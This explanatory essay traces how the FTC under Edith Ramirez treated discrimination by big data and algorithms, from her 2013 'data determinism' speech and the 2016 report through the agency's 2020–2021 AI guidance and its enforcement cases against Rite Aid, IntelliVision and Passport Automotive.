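# The Legacy of Edith Ramirez's Big Data Work in US Regulation of AI

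## What the FTC said about big data and discrimination under Ramirez, 2013–2016

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Congress created it in 1914 and allowed presidents to remove its commissioners only for cause, a protection the Supreme Court ended in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Edith Ramirez joined the Commission in April 2010 and, according to her FTC biography, chaired it from March 4, 2013 to January 25, 2017.

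Between 2013 and 2016, companies were starting to use "big data", very large collections of information about consumers, to predict who would repay a loan or stay in a job. Under Ramirez, the FTC took the position that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws applied to discriminatory uses of such predictions. This position appears mainly in a speech Ramirez gave in 2013 and a report the Commission issued in 2016. Agency staff repeated it in guidance on artificial intelligence in 2020 and 2021.

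### Data determinism

*The Privacy Challenges of Big Data* (Ramirez, 2013), a keynote to a technology policy forum in Aspen, Colorado, on August 19, 2013, was mostly about privacy. It described five hazards, including data breaches and the hoarding of personal information for no set purpose. Only the last was mainly about unfair decisions. Ramirez called it "data determinism," the risk that companies might judge people on "inferences or correlations that may be unwarranted" instead of on concrete facts. Someone could be denied a loan, a job or a school place because an algorithm had grouped them with people who had done badly, regardless of their own conduct.

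Ramirez focused on who is harmed by a mistake. She said a company that relies on correlations will generally make the right call, and can perhaps live with one mistake in every ten or hundred cases. But to the consumer who is wrongly judged, the result "may feel like arbitrariness-by-algorithm". For example, a lender may be very satisfied with software that gets one in a hundred applicants wrong, but if it screens a million applicants, it will misjudge 10,000 people.

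Ramirez did not want companies to stop making data-driven decisions, which she said might be an important step forward. She conceded that human decisions also go wrong, through missing information or bias. But she wanted transparency, oversight, and a way to correct decisions that hurt wrongly categorized people. At the very least, companies had to make sure that their algorithms were not accidentally sorting people by categories that society had ruled out "by law or ethics", such as race, gender or sexual orientation. She did not use the legal term "disparate impact", but accidental sorting by race is close to what that doctrine covers.

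Ramirez thought the government could keep up with big data, whose challenges were familiar even if their scale was not. She described the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) as arguably the first "big data" privacy law, since Congress had passed it out of worry about the growing databases of the 1970s. But she also wanted stronger laws. In the same speech, she renewed the FTC's call for a general privacy law, backed its request for power to fine companies with poor data security, and urged Congress to end the exception that kept phone carriers outside the agency's jurisdiction.

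### From the workshop to the report

The FTC took up discrimination directly at a public workshop in Washington on September 15, 2014. The workshop was meant to explore how big data affects American consumers, including those on low incomes, according to the FTC's *Big Data* (2014) event page. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2014), Ramirez voiced concern about "discrimination by algorithm", whether or not a company intended it. She also said that big data could reduce discrimination, and praised a New York City program that combined eviction records with data from emergency shelters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Wants Tools to Increase Transparency and Trust in Big Data* reports that she also called at the workshop for a serious conversation about "industry's ethical obligations".

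Solon Barocas, then a researcher at Princeton, gave the opening talk. He said that the purpose of data mining is to draw distinctions between people, so the difficulty is telling acceptable distinctions from unacceptable ones. The FTC's *Big Data* (2014) slides for his talk describe "data mining" as "machine learning", so the technique behind much of what people now call AI was already on the agenda.

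Sixteen months later, the FTC published *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?* (2016), whose subtitle repeats the workshop's question. The report drew on the workshop, sixty-five public comments, an earlier seminar on consumer scoring, and recent research. According to the FTC press release, the Commission voted 4–0 to issue it, making it a Commission report rather than a staff document or a personal paper by Ramirez. It does not use her phrase "data determinism," but it raises the same concern, listing among the risks that people would lose opportunities because of what others had done. It cites a credit card company that had rated customers as riskier for using their cards to pay for marriage counseling or tire repair, based on its experience with other customers.

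The commissioners limited the report to commercial uses of consumer data and wrote that they were not trying to identify gaps in the law. The report outlined three bodies of law, followed by a set of questions. In *FTC Report Examines Legal and Policy Considerations for Big Data Analytics*, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients that the agency was proposing no new law or policy and was advising companies that existing ones could already apply to them.

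### Credit reports without names

The FCRA governs consumer reports, meaning information that one company compiles and sells so that another can decide on a person's credit, employment, insurance or housing. The seller must use reasonable procedures to make the information as accurate as possible and let people see and correct it. The buyer must notify a person when a report has counted against them. Credit bureaus are the usual sellers, but the FTC had already applied the law to other companies. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle allegations that it had marketed profiles, drawn partly from social networks, to human resources departments. A disclaimer on Spokeo's website that it was not a consumer reporting agency did not protect it from the FTC's action.

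A company may use data from its own dealings with its customers without triggering the act's duties, but the act may apply when an outside firm does the analysis. The FTC gave an example in which a woman applies for credit, and the application asks for her zip code and for information about her social media use and shopping. The lender removes whatever identifies her and sends the rest to an analytics firm. The firm works out how creditworthy people in that zip code with similar habits are, and returns a score, knowing that the lender will use it for a credit decision. The firm never needs to learn who she is, but the Commission wrote that it would still "likely" treat the score as a consumer report, because the analysis starts from information about a particular consumer and ends in a decision about her.

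A lender might instead use a search engine to find a table of average credit scores for every zip code in the country, and use it to set general policy. The table would probably not be a consumer report, since nobody prepared it with any applicant in mind. But if the lender turned someone down because of the table, it would have to disclose the nature of the information if that person asked in writing.

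The example contradicted 2011 advice from FTC staff, who had written that information which does not identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a company uses it in part to decide on eligibility. On that reading, a scoring firm could have escaped its duties of accuracy and correction by deleting names. In footnote 85 of the 2016 report, the commissioners said they did not believe the staff's statement was accurate. The report proposed nothing new, but this change came fairly close, and WilmerHale rightly drew its clients' attention to it. Although the footnote did not bind courts, it showed companies how the Commission meant to use its enforcement powers.

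### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the zip code lender

The second body of law consists of the federal equal opportunity statutes, which cover employment, housing, disability, age, genetic information and credit. The FTC enforces only one of the statutes it lists, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, age, marital status or receipt of public assistance. Many of the report's most vivid examples are about hiring, where other agencies have to act.

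A plaintiff under these laws typically has to show disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, and statistical evidence does not justify it. For example, a lender may not refuse people credit or offer them worse terms because they are single, even if big data shows that single people repay less often than married people.

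Disparate impact concerns rules that don't mention a protected characteristic but affect protected groups unequally. The Commission's example was a company that makes credit decisions by zip code, which can have this effect because ethnic groups are often concentrated in particular zip codes. Suppose, hypothetically, that such a lender approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 36 of every 100 Black applicants, a gap of 24 points. (The Commission named no figure at which a gap becomes too large.) The lender can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, for instance that zip codes predict who will default. That defense can fail if a less discriminatory method would reasonably meet the same need. If a model using applicants' own payment histories predicted default just as well, and approved 57 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants,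 the zip code rule might violate ECOA even though the lender never considered race and its predictions were sound. Without such an alternative, the rule could be lawful despite the gap.

Disparate impact was an established legal theory in 2016. The FTC had used it in two cases against mortgage lenders, which settled after complaints in 2008 and 2009. In both, minority applicants paid higher prices that their credit characteristics could not explain. The cases were based on the lenders' failure to monitor their loan officers, not on an algorithm. According to the National Consumer Law Center, Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, had also included a version of the disparate-impact test since 1977. The theory is no longer federal policy. An April 2026 rule removed the test from Regulation B, and the FTC dropped disparate-impact claims that August.

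The commissioners were less sure about the legality of targeted advertising. If analytics showed that single women were more likely to apply for expensive subprime credit, a woman who would qualify for a better card might see only the subprime one. The commissioners wrote that in most cases, advertising an offer to a particular community is unlikely by itself to violate ECOA if anyone may apply, unless it leads to unlawful disparities in actual lending. They still advised caution. In a footnote, they observed that ECOA requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which "may be challenging" when the reasons come from big data analytics.

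### Caution on Section 5

The third part of the legal framework was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Its advantage is that it covers most companies in most markets, while the FCRA and ECOA apply only to particular kinds of transaction. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

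None of those elements mentions discrimination, and the commissioners approached the subject indirectly, through companies that sell data to wrongdoers. They drew on two fraud cases. In one, the FTC alleged that the data broker ChoicePoint had sold personal information on more than 163,000 people to identity thieves despite obvious red flags. In the other, it alleged that Sequoia One had sold the details of payday loan applicants to a buyer that then took millions of dollars from their accounts. From these cases the FTC concluded that companies "must not" sell analytics products to customers they know, or have reason to know, will use them for fraud. In the next sentence, it wrote only that Section 5 "may also apply" when customers use the products to discriminate. The footnote cites no enforcement case, only an earlier FTC report on data brokers.

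The executive summary drops the distinction and flatly prohibits sales for "fraudulent or discriminatory purposes." A checklist later in the report is nearly as firm and tells companies not to sell to a customer they know will discriminate. The summary's rule is therefore stronger than the legal discussion supports. Even so, it concerns sellers who know, or ought to know, about a customer's purposes. It does not establish that a company acts unfairly whenever its own model unintentionally produces worse results for one race than for another.

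### The four questions

After covering the law, the report turned to research and to four questions that the Commission encouraged companies to ask themselves. These questions were separate from the report's legal checklist, and a bad answer to one did not necessarily mean a company had broken any law.

The first question was "How representative is your data set?" Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' smartphones to find potholes. Its developers realized that poorer residents were less likely to carry smartphones, so the data might steer road repairs toward richer neighborhoods. They gave the app to city workers who covered the whole city and added those readings to the public's.

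The next question was whether a company's model accounts for biases. A hiring algorithm that considers only graduates of "top tier" colleges may incorporate any biases those colleges had in admissions. The commissioners drew on *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a then-forthcoming article by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. They quoted its warning that data mining can "reproduce existing patterns of discrimination". They also cited it for the points that a seemingly neutral variable may work as a proxy for a protected class and that a company may use data mining to disguise intentional discrimination. In a footnote, they acknowledged that fixing such problems can be awkward, because a company may have to collect demographic information it would not otherwise have collected to find out whether its data reflects past prejudice.

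The example for the third question, accuracy, was Google Flu Trends, a machine-learning system that estimated flu cases from Google searches. It seemed to work at first but later became badly inaccurate, perhaps because people also search for flu when the local news reports an outbreak on the other side of the world. How much such errors matter depends on their consequences. If 30 percent of people who buy diapers respond to an advertisement for baby formula, the other 70 percent can throw it away. But if people who avoid social media were 30 percent more likely to be identity thieves, and a phone company therefore demanded extra documents from all of them, some honest customers would fail to get a contract and might never learn why. Ramirez had made much the same point about tolerable error rates at Aspen, though the commissioners did not cite her speech for it.

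The fourth question was whether reliance on big data raises ethical or fairness concerns, and it goes furthest beyond the law. One company had found that employees who live closer to work stay in their jobs longer. Another left commuting distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in racial composition. The Commission offered this as an example of balancing prediction against fairness, but it did not say how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up.

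### Those who thought the worry overstated

The Commission's report also included the views of people who thought these concerns were exaggerated. Some argued that any statistical analysis risks disparate impact, so big data had added nothing new. Others said data could help counter discrimination. In one experiment the report cites, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than the same résumés with African-American-sounding names, a bias that can be detected only by counting callbacks. Another study found that Black and Latino buyers paid about 2 percent more than other buyers for cars offline, but similar prices online, where the seller could not see them. The Commission concluded that big data offered both new ways to discriminate and new remedies.

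Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican commissioner, voted for the report but objected in a separate statement that it presented fears about inaccurate data without considering the economics. Businesses want accurate information, she argued, and if one lender wrongly writes off a group of poor but reliable borrowers, a rival with a better algorithm can profit by lending to them. She cited *Moneyball*, the book about a baseball team that won by hiring players whom others had undervalued out of habit. She also thought that poorer people had the most to gain, because nearly all high earners already have credit files, while lenders need better data to tell which low earners are safe borrowers. She thought too much attention to "hypothetical harms" might discourage tools that would help them.

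Ohlhausen's argument is a good answer to the fear of sloppy prediction, and the report offers no real reply beyond a footnote recording her view. It works less well against the zip code lender, whose predictions may be accurate. No competitor gains by correcting a rule that makes money, and disparate impact law exists partly for that case. The argument also doesn't fully address Ramirez's concern about the one person in a hundred who is misjudged, unless finding those people is worth the effort for a rival. Ohlhausen acknowledged that some uses of accurate data, such as lists of people who are easy to swindle, could undermine market forces, and she thought the report handled the law on those uses well. When Ramirez announced her departure in January 2017, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that analysts expected Ohlhausen to take over as chair.

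## How FTC guidance and outside writers applied the report to AI

In November 2018, nearly two years after Ramirez left, the FTC held a two-day hearing on algorithms, artificial intelligence and predictive analytics at Howard University's law school in Washington. On its page for the hearing, the FTC asked how well the FTC Act, the FCRA and ECOA dealt with these technologies. The commission's 2016 report had covered the same three laws, but the page does not mention it. The page lists a 2011 forum on facial recognition and a 2017 forum on financial technology as examples of earlier events, but not the 2014 big data workshop. However, Tiffany George, an FTC privacy attorney, moderated panels at both the workshop and the hearing.

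In the closing roundtable, Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, praised the "very rich, robust reports" on algorithmic bias that the FTC had produced "last year or the year before" (FTC transcript, *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*, 2018). She gave no title, but she probably meant the 2016 report. Earlier in the session, however, she had said there had been no thorough conversation about whether credit, housing and other civil rights laws apply to AI, although much of the report was about that question.

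Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, said that credit scores built from unconventional data and used for "almost the same purposes" as ordinary ones were unregulated. She had made a similar complaint at the 2014 workshop, and the commissioners cited it in their report. They also wrote that they would likely treat such a score as a consumer report if a lender used it to decide on a particular applicant. Dixon may have been thinking of uses that don't involve such a decision, but the report had evidently not settled the question for her, even though she knew the subject well.

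Two other panelists wanted firmer rules. Justin Brookman of Consumers Union, who had worked in the FTC's technology office, said companies should have a legal duty to test their systems and that outsiders should be able to test them too. He thought it would be hard to establish these requirements under Section 5. He also suggested keeping social media activity and grocery purchases out of credit scores, even if they predict repayment. The commissioners had treated similar data as usable if companies followed the FCRA and ECOA. Brookman thought the wait-and-see approach had been inadequate and that the "regulatory humility" Ohlhausen used to recommend should not turn into "regulatory timidity".

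Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took a position closer to Ohlhausen's. He argued that a bank whose algorithm rejects good borrowers loses money, so regulators should concentrate on areas where companies have no such incentive. But he also proposed testing whether a company whose algorithm had caused significant harm could verify that the system was working as intended, and whether it could find and correct harmful results. A company that failed one test would face a moderate penalty, and one that failed both would face a heavy one. Neither Brookman nor New mentioned the four questions, which carried no penalty.

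### Andrew Smith's post of April 2020

The clearest borrowing from the 2016 report is in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (2020), a post on the FTC's website by Andrew Smith, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020) dates the post to April 8, 2020. Smith first cited the report as advice to companies on how to reduce the opportunity for bias. Near the end, he cited it again, wrote that "any operator of an algorithm should ask four key questions", and repeated the report's four questions word for word, including the term "big data".

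Smith had not worked under Ramirez. Joseph Simons, the FTC chairman under President Trump, appointed him in May 2018. The Commission approved the appointment 3–2, with both Democrats opposed, according to The Intercept (2018). Smith came from the law firm Covington & Burling, where he helped lead the financial services practice, the FTC said when it announced his appointment.

Andrew Smith knew the report's four questions before he reused them at the FTC, though this does not prove that reusing them was his own idea. In 2016, he and a Covington colleague, Nonaka, had summarized the report for companies, including all four questions. *Federal Trade Commission Staff Report on Big Data* called it a "helpful resource", especially for businesses new to consumer finance law. (The summary's title is wrong, since the report came from the Commission and not from its staff.) The summary also pointed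 out a law that the commissioners had not noted, the Dodd-Frank Act, which bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. Business Law Today's *Andrew M. Smith* confirms that the Covington lawyer and the FTC official are the same person by listing both jobs, and Covington (2021) announced his return to the firm.

Smith made the questions sound firmer. The commissioners had "encouraged" companies that use big data to consider them, while he wrote that any operator of an algorithm "should" ask them. Taken literally, that includes banks, which the FTC Act largely exempts from the agency's authority. The post was still only business guidance, so a company did not break the law merely by ignoring the questions. Smith also left out the examples that had explained them, such as the pothole app and Google Flu Trends, so readers had to go back to the report to see what a good answer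 looked like.

Elsewhere in the post, he reused the example of the zip code lender, warning that the FTC could challenge such a company under ECOA. He then advised companies to test their algorithms rigorously before use and periodically afterwards. The FTC's 2016 compliance checklist had included a question about harm to protected groups. A company could hardly answer that question without testing its algorithms, but the checklist does not specify when to do so.

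Smith also described how the agency looks for illegal discrimination. Suppose a lender removes race and census tract from its pricing model, but Black borrowers still pay 11 percent interest on average and white borrowers 9 percent. By Smith's account, staff would check the inputs for ethnic factors and for proxies such as census tract, and might find nothing wrong. They would still examine the outcomes, including the price people pay for credit. If the model appeared to have a disparate impact, they would review the company's justification, which might be that the model tracks the risk of default. Finally, they would consider whether a less discriminatory model could achieve the same results.

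The 2016 report had already included the last two steps in its description of the law. Smith presented the whole sequence as something the FTC does, which gave companies a procedure they could copy. For a lender worried about an investigation, this was probably more useful than the four questions.

Smith's advice on explanations was also firmer than the report's. The commissioners had noted in a footnote that refusals based on big data might be hard to explain. Smith acknowledged that some people might find algorithms too difficult to explain but did not accept this as an excuse. Lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and "your score was too low" is not enough, so they have to know what data their model uses and how it arrives at a decision. He advised companies that use AI to make other decisions about consumers to consider how they would explain those decisions if a customer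 asked.

On the third question, about accuracy, Smith turned to lending law, which encourages the use of models that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A lender builds such a model from reasonably recent data on both creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and validates it by accepted statistical methods. The lender then revalidates the model from time to time, which should catch failures like that of Google Flu Trends, and adjusts it if its predictions get worse.

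Other parts of the post resemble earlier work without citing it. Smith described a tenant-screening score that might draw on social media use and shopping history, the same kinds of data the commissioners had mentioned in their example of a credit score. He also suggested that companies consider letting customers see and dispute the data used to make important decisions about them, even if it came from the customers themselves. Ramirez had asked for something similar at Aspen in 2013, but Smith took the idea from the FCRA. He did not mention Ramirez or "data determinism", and he credited the 2016 report to the FTC and "the Commission".

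Smith's main example of AI bias was newer than the report. Outside researchers had found that an algorithm meant to direct medical help to the sickest patients favored healthier white patients over sicker Black ones, even though the people using it meant well. Smith suggested that companies consider bringing in independent experts, who could examine their systems without relying on the companies to ask the right questions.

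### From "may also apply" to "the sale or use"

A year later, on April 19, 2021, the FTC published another post, *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*. The law firm K&L Gates (2021) names Elisa Jillson as the post's author, and the law professor Ryan Calo (2021) described her as a staff attorney. By then, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the two Democrats who had voted against Smith's appointment, had become the Commission's acting chair.

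Jillson used the 2016 report as evidence of the FTC's experience. In her post for the FTC, she wrote that the agency had used its expertise "to report on big data analytics and machine learning", to hold a hearing and to issue guidance on AI. She did not give the report's title in the text, but *FTC* (2021), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), identifies it as the 2016 report. The hearing she listed alongside it, held in 2018, had barely acknowledged the report.

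Jillson's first piece of advice is very close to one of the four questions, though she did not repeat the questions themselves. In 2016, the commissioners told companies to consider whether their data sets were "missing information about certain populations". Jillson warned about a data set "missing information from particular populations", which could make an AI model unfair to legally protected groups. She probably had this passage in mind, since she cited the report elsewhere in the post, but she did not attribute the warning to it. She added that a company should limit where or how it uses a model to account for any shortcomings in the data. Her advice to test an algorithm before use and periodically afterwards is almost identical to Smith's.

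The larger change concerned Section 5. In 2016, the commissioners wrote that it "may also apply" to companies that sell analytics products to customers who use them to discriminate. Jillson later wrote that Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices "would include the sale or use of – for example – racially biased algorithms".

Under the 2016 wording, a firm that sells tenant-scoring software is at risk if it knows, or has reason to know, that a landlord wants the software to keep out Black applicants. Jillson's sentence does not mention the customer's purpose or what the seller knew. If the software is racially biased, the firm may be in trouble for selling it and the landlord for using it, even if neither meant to discriminate. The commissioners had not ruled out a case against a user, since they wrote that the test was always whether a company was "offering or using" analytics unfairly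 or deceptively. But they had not said that a biased result could make the use unfair.

Later in the post, Jillson qualified her claim by setting out the full unfairness test, under which bias alone does not make a practice unfair. Her example was a model that finds likely customers by considering race, color, religion and sex, and so produces "digital redlining", the online version of refusing service to minority neighborhoods. Using race as an input is close to disparate treatment. The zip code lender is a harder case, and Jillson did not explain how the unfairness test would apply to it. But she warned about well-intentioned algorithms that perpetuate racial inequity, so she presumably meant to cover such cases too. She cited no case in which the FTC had treated a biased algorithm as an unfair practice.

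Her argument based on deception was stronger. If a developer promises clients "100% unbiased hiring decisions" but built its product on data that lacked racial or gender diversity, the FTC can challenge the promise as deceptive. The agency doesn't enforce the employment discrimination laws, but a false claim about hiring software falls within its ordinary work.

Lawyers noticed the difference in tone. In 2016, the law firm BakerHostetler told companies they could "take comfort" in the report's "very limited application of FTC unfairness authority". In 2021, the law firm Wiley wrote in *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement* that the agency would use its FTC Act authority against the sale and use of biased algorithms. Wiley linked the post to Slaughter's aim to promote racial equity through consumer protection. Calo, who had spoken at the 2018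 hearing, called the post a shot across the AI industry's bow and remarked on its "tough and specific rhetoric".

EPIC overstated the authority of a 2021 FTC staff blog post when it reported that the agency had "announced" that selling or using racially biased algorithms violated the FTC Act. Four commissioners had voted for the cautious wording of the 2016 report, while the stronger 2021 wording came from staff. The post showed companies how some people at the agency read the law, but it could not bind a court and did not commit the commissioners to bring a case.

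### A record of the problem

In March 2023, Upturn, a nonprofit that works on fairness in technology, wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying whether commercial data practices harm disadvantaged communities. Upturn's *Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights Request for Comment* (2023) lists the report among six federal documents to show that the government had described discrimination by automated systems for nearly a decade. The others include White House reports from 2014 and 2016, the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and a 2023 executive order on racial equity.

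Upturn quoted the two White House reports on the harm that big data can do, but quoted the FTC report only on its aim of educating businesses about the relevant laws and research. It did not rely on the FTC report's reading of the FCRA, ECOA or Section 5. Like Smith and Jillson, Upturn credited the FTC and not Ramirez.

Upturn also wanted much more than education. It argued that civil rights protections had "not kept pace with technological change" and that federal agencies needed new resources, structures and legal powers. The commissioners had chosen not to look for gaps in the law in 2016, but Upturn asked the NTIA to examine the country's civil rights laws and suggest updates. It said large companies in areas such as housing, jobs and credit should be expected to test their automated systems for discrimination. Upturn did not criticize the four questions directly, but a company could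 answer all four to its own satisfaction without doing what Upturn asked.

Upturn also raised a practical difficulty with testing. To check whether its algorithm treats Black applicants worse, a lender has to know, at least roughly, which applicants are Black. But ECOA and Regulation B generally prohibit lenders from collecting data on race and ethnicity, with exceptions for home mortgages and some business loans. The commissioners had mentioned this problem in a 2016 footnote. Smith and Jillson told companies to test for discrimination but didn't explain where to get that information.

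One workaround is to estimate a person's race or ethnicity. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses the person's surname and address. If the surname is common among Latino Americans and the address is in a mostly Latino neighborhood, the method gives a high probability that the person is Latino. A lender can then use these probabilities to compare approval rates or prices across groups. Individual estimates will sometimes be wrong, but Upturn considered such methods useful for detecting overall disparities. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method to check non-mortgage lenders, and the FTC used it in research. Upturn wanted the government to give companies clear guidance on collecting or inferring demographic data, and to reconsider the legal bans on collecting it.

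## Enforcement against biased algorithms and the dispute over FTC authority, 2021–2024

In its 2016 report and later guidance, the FTC told companies that it could use existing law against discriminatory algorithms. Between 2021 and 2024, it brought a major case over a face-matching system whose errors, it alleged, disproportionately affected women and people of color, and another over a company's claim that its software had no bias. It also began to treat discrimination itself as an unfair practice, but only in cases against car dealers. None of these cases involved a company like the zip code lender, whose predictions may be accurate even though its approvals are unequal.

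In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had built from their photos. The agency later used this remedy again.

### False matches at Rite Aid

In December 2023, the FTC sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the complaint by the FTC (2023), employees put pictures of people they suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing on a watchlist, which grew to tens of thousands of entries. Cameras captured the faces of people entering a store, and software compared them with the watchlist and gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, which for most entries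 was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

Many of the watchlist pictures were blurry or badly lit, which made false matches more likely. One executive told a vendor that a picture uploaded earlier that day had caused "dozens of false alerts". Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It didn't ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software, and the contract disclaimed any responsibility for accuracy. Rite Aid later adopted a system that let employees report bad matches, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

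Some of the results were absurd. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees acting on false matches stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

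The FTC gave two reasons why these harms were spread unevenly. One was where Rite Aid had installed the system. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. On those figures, stores in these other areas were about six times as likely to have the system as the rest.

The other reason was the quality of the matches. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in white areas, and so were alerts for watchlist entries with typically female names. Low-scoring matches are more often wrong, so the agency concluded that these groups faced a higher risk of false accusation. The inference is reasonable, but it does not rest on a count of false matches by race, which Rite Aid's poor records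 would have made very difficult. In its press release, the FTC said without qualification that the technology was more likely to produce false positives in Black and Asian communities. For Latino shoppers, the complaint's specific evidence concerned store locations, not scores.

Despite this evidence, the FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness rather than discrimination, because the company had used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to address the risk of false matches. Shoppers were publicly accused, searched, or turned away without needed medicine, and they could hardly avoid these injuries because Rite Aid had not told them about the system. A white man whom employees wrongly accused would have suffered the same kind of injury. Race and gender mattered to the charge because the higher risk to some groups was foreseeable and Rite Aid had never checked for it. EPIC's *FTC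 Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) called the company's conduct discriminatory, which fits the facts the agency alleged better than it fits the legal charge.

The consent order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's business guidance, the company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. If it later uses any automated biometric system for security, it must have solid proof of accuracy beforehand and keep testing. It must also notify people when it adds them to the system or acts against them because of it, and shut the system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies are contributing to a risk of harm. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from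 facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The commissioners approved the case 3–0, but the Commission had no Republican members at the time.

Rite Aid was the case from this period closest to the concerns of the Ramirez years. The 2016 report had posed four questions that companies were free to ignore, and the third was about accuracy. The FTC charged Rite Aid with breaking the law in part because it had failed to ask about accuracy. The shoppers also resembled the people Ramirez had worried about in 2013, whom a company misjudges because its system is right often enough for the company's own purposes. The body of the complaint does not cite the 2016 report, but Ramirez's name appears in an attachment, a 2010 data security order that she had joined as a commissioner and that Rite Aid had allegedly violated.

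### IntelliVision's promise of "zero" bias

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as a home security system that lets people in by scanning their faces. The company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, a complaint announced in December 2024, the company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and it ranked outside the top 100 for how often it failed to recognize the right person. IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support its claim about bias.

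The FTC charged IntelliVision with deception, so the agency did not have to show that unequal error rates were themselves illegal. The case closely resembled Jillson's 2021 example of falsely advertised hiring software. The proposed order, described in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), bars the company for 20 years from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company must also have reliable tests to support any such claim. But it does not have to make its error rates more equal, and a rival with the same error rates that never mentioned bias could not have faced this charge.

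The narrow theory had support from both parties. The FTC reported that the commissioners voted 5–0 to make the order final, and Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the announcement to January 14, 2025. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who later became chairman, had explained his vote in December in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He declined to define bias as a difference in error rates, and wrote that other definitions might depend on the developers' intentions, how careful they were, or whether a disparity reflects something real. But IntelliVision had not told customers which meaning it intended, so it had to be able to support every reasonable one.

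For example, a system might wrongly reject 1 in 100 men and 3 in 100 women. Its developers might call it unbiased because they had worked hard to balance the training data. But a customer could reasonably take "zero gender bias" to mean equal error rates, which would make the claim false. Ferguson's approach lets the FTC punish the claim without deciding how fair an algorithm has to be.

### Passport and discrimination as an unfair practice

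The FTC made its boldest legal claim in October 2022, in a case that did not involve an algorithm. Passport Automotive, a group of car dealerships around Washington, added a standard markup of two percentage points to the loans it arranged. Employees could lower the markup for specific reasons, such as a competing offer, and were supposed to document why. The FTC alleged that Passport did not follow these rules and that, over three years, Black customers paid an average of $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers $235 more (Phillips, 2022, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*). It also alleged that the company charged both groups extra fees more often. Passport agreed to pay $3.38 million for refunds, and each dealership had to either charge every customer the same markup or charge none.

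The allegations resemble the FTC's mortgage cases of 2008 and 2009, in which lenders had failed to monitor their loan officers. Unlike in those cases, the agency pleaded the same disparity both as a violation of ECOA and as an unfair practice under Section 5. According to Phillips, a Republican, the Commission had never before alleged that the disparate impact of a business practice was unfair. The unfairness count changed nothing for Passport, but it could have mattered a great deal for AI outside lending, such as algorithms that set retail prices or decide who sees an offer.

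The theory seems to have come from Democratic commissioners, not the 2016 report. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, traces it to Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who urged the agency in May 2020 to use unfairness "to tackle discriminatory algorithms". Slaughter had made a similar argument in a speech that January, which the trade group CDIA quotes. Both statements came before Jillson's post. The IntelliVision complaint does not cite the 2016 report, and neither do Ferguson's statement in that case, Phillips's dissent in Passport, or the majority's statement in a later car dealer case, Coulter. The report would have been a poor fit for the majority's argument anyway, because its Section 5 passage mainly concerned companies that sell data products to wrongdoers.

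The agency also considered a general rule. In August 2022, it asked for public comment on commercial surveillance, including how common algorithmic discrimination was, how to measure it, and whether the agency's authority over unfair practices allowed rules against it. It had not proposed a rule by the end of 2024.

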